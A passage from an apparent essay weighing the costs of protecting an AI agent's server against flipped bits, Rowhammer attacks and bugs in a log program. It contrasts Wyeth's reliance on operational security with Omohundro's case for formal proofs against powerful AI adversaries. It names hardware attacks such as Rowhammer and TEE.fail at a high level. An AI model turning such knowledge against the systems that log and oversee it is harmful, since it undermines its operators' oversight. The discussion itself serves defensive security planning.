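| Weights altered after the commitment | A cryptographic proof of every output | About $17.5 million |

Some of these measures protect against more than one risk. A second card that repeats all the work would also expose a flipped bit in one card's memory if the flip changed an output. It is less reliable against a Rowhammer attack, because hostile programs that can run on both cards could alter both copies of the weights. A cryptographic proof would catch any wrong output, whether the cause was a flipped bit, faulty arithmetic or Rowhammer. Neither the second card nor the cryptographic proof would fix a bug in the log program, and proving that program correct wouldn't prevent a neutron from flipping a bit.

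If each alteration does $100,000 of damage and there is a 5% chance each year that someone exploits a bug in the log program, the expected loss is $5,000 a year. A $2,400 proof written with AI is then worth buying, but a handwritten one isn't. If the owner runs the same software on 100 servers, the expected loss rises to $500,000 a year but the proof costs the same, so even the most expensive handwritten proof is worth buying.

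Repeating every calculation is harder to justify. It requires a second card, which costs $17,520 a year, while the expected loss is only $250 a year at the rate of known silent errors in Meta's Llama 3 run. Rechecking 1% of outputs costs $175 a year and would at least expose a card that is often wrong.

The Rowhammer defence may also cost less than the table suggests. If the other programs need a card for only ten hours a week, renting one for those hours costs about $1,040 a year. The defence protects against Rowhammer attacks, which no proof of the log program can do, because the proof assumes the memory works. If the agent's operator is a tenant, the defence doesn't protect against the server's owner, who can reach the hardware directly.

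The 5% is invented, and the decision depends heavily on it. If the chance were 1%, the expected loss would be only $1,000, and even the AI-written proof would cost more than it saved on a single server.

### Security practice or proof?

Wyeth thinks an environment that reads an agent's code and tries to manipulate the agent poses a fairly ordinary engineering problem. He would handle it with good operational security and cryptography, and doesn't expect a general theory of agents to help much. He also thinks theorists exaggerate how often an agent will face an adversary with access to its code.

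The single server supports much of his case. Moving hostile programs to another card is ordinary security practice, and it removes a risk that the software proof does not address. Martin Dehnel-Wild of the software company Kry10 made a similar economic argument at the seL4 Summit in 2026, although he builds verified systems himself. In his view, security means making an attack so costly that adversaries go elsewhere.

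This reasoning is weaker when attacks become cheap. TEE.fail used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract keys that customers had relied on to identify genuine hardware. The weakness was in the memory encryption itself, so an owner who relies on cryptography also relies on the scheme the chip's manufacturer chose.

Omohundro accepts that a weak model of a system is often good enough against a typical human attacker, but he expects a powerful AI to search for whatever the model leaves out. Engineers design chips in layers and usually assume that each layer hides the details of the one below. Rowhammer attacks violate this assumption by exploiting physical effects below the digital layer, and Omohundro describes the attempts to patch them as a cat-and-mouse game that the attackers are winning. A proof rules out every attack within its model, including those that the designer of a patch would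 not have anticipated. He therefore considers proof against a specified class of adversaries the only practical way to get real assurance.

The history of Rowhammer on GPUs supports Omohundro's doubts about patches, since error correction stopped the first attacks but failed against a later one. He also expected AI to make verified software quick and cheap to produce, and xv6 and SafeJIT are good early evidence for that. But both proofs assume that memory keeps what a program writes to it, and Rowhammer breaks that assumption. Omohundro's ideal solution is chips that provably behave according to their digital design. He proposes having AI rewrite programs for the many vulnerable chips already in use.

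Until someone supplies those proofs, an owner has to rely on Wyeth's kind of defence below the digital layer. Above that layer, AI-written proofs for small, stable programs are already cheap enough to compete with the alternatives, and cheaper AI attacks would strengthen the case for buying them. If AI raised the yearly chance that someone exploits a bug in the log program from 5% to 20%, the expected yearly loss on one server would rise from $5,000 to $20,000, while the proof would cost no more.
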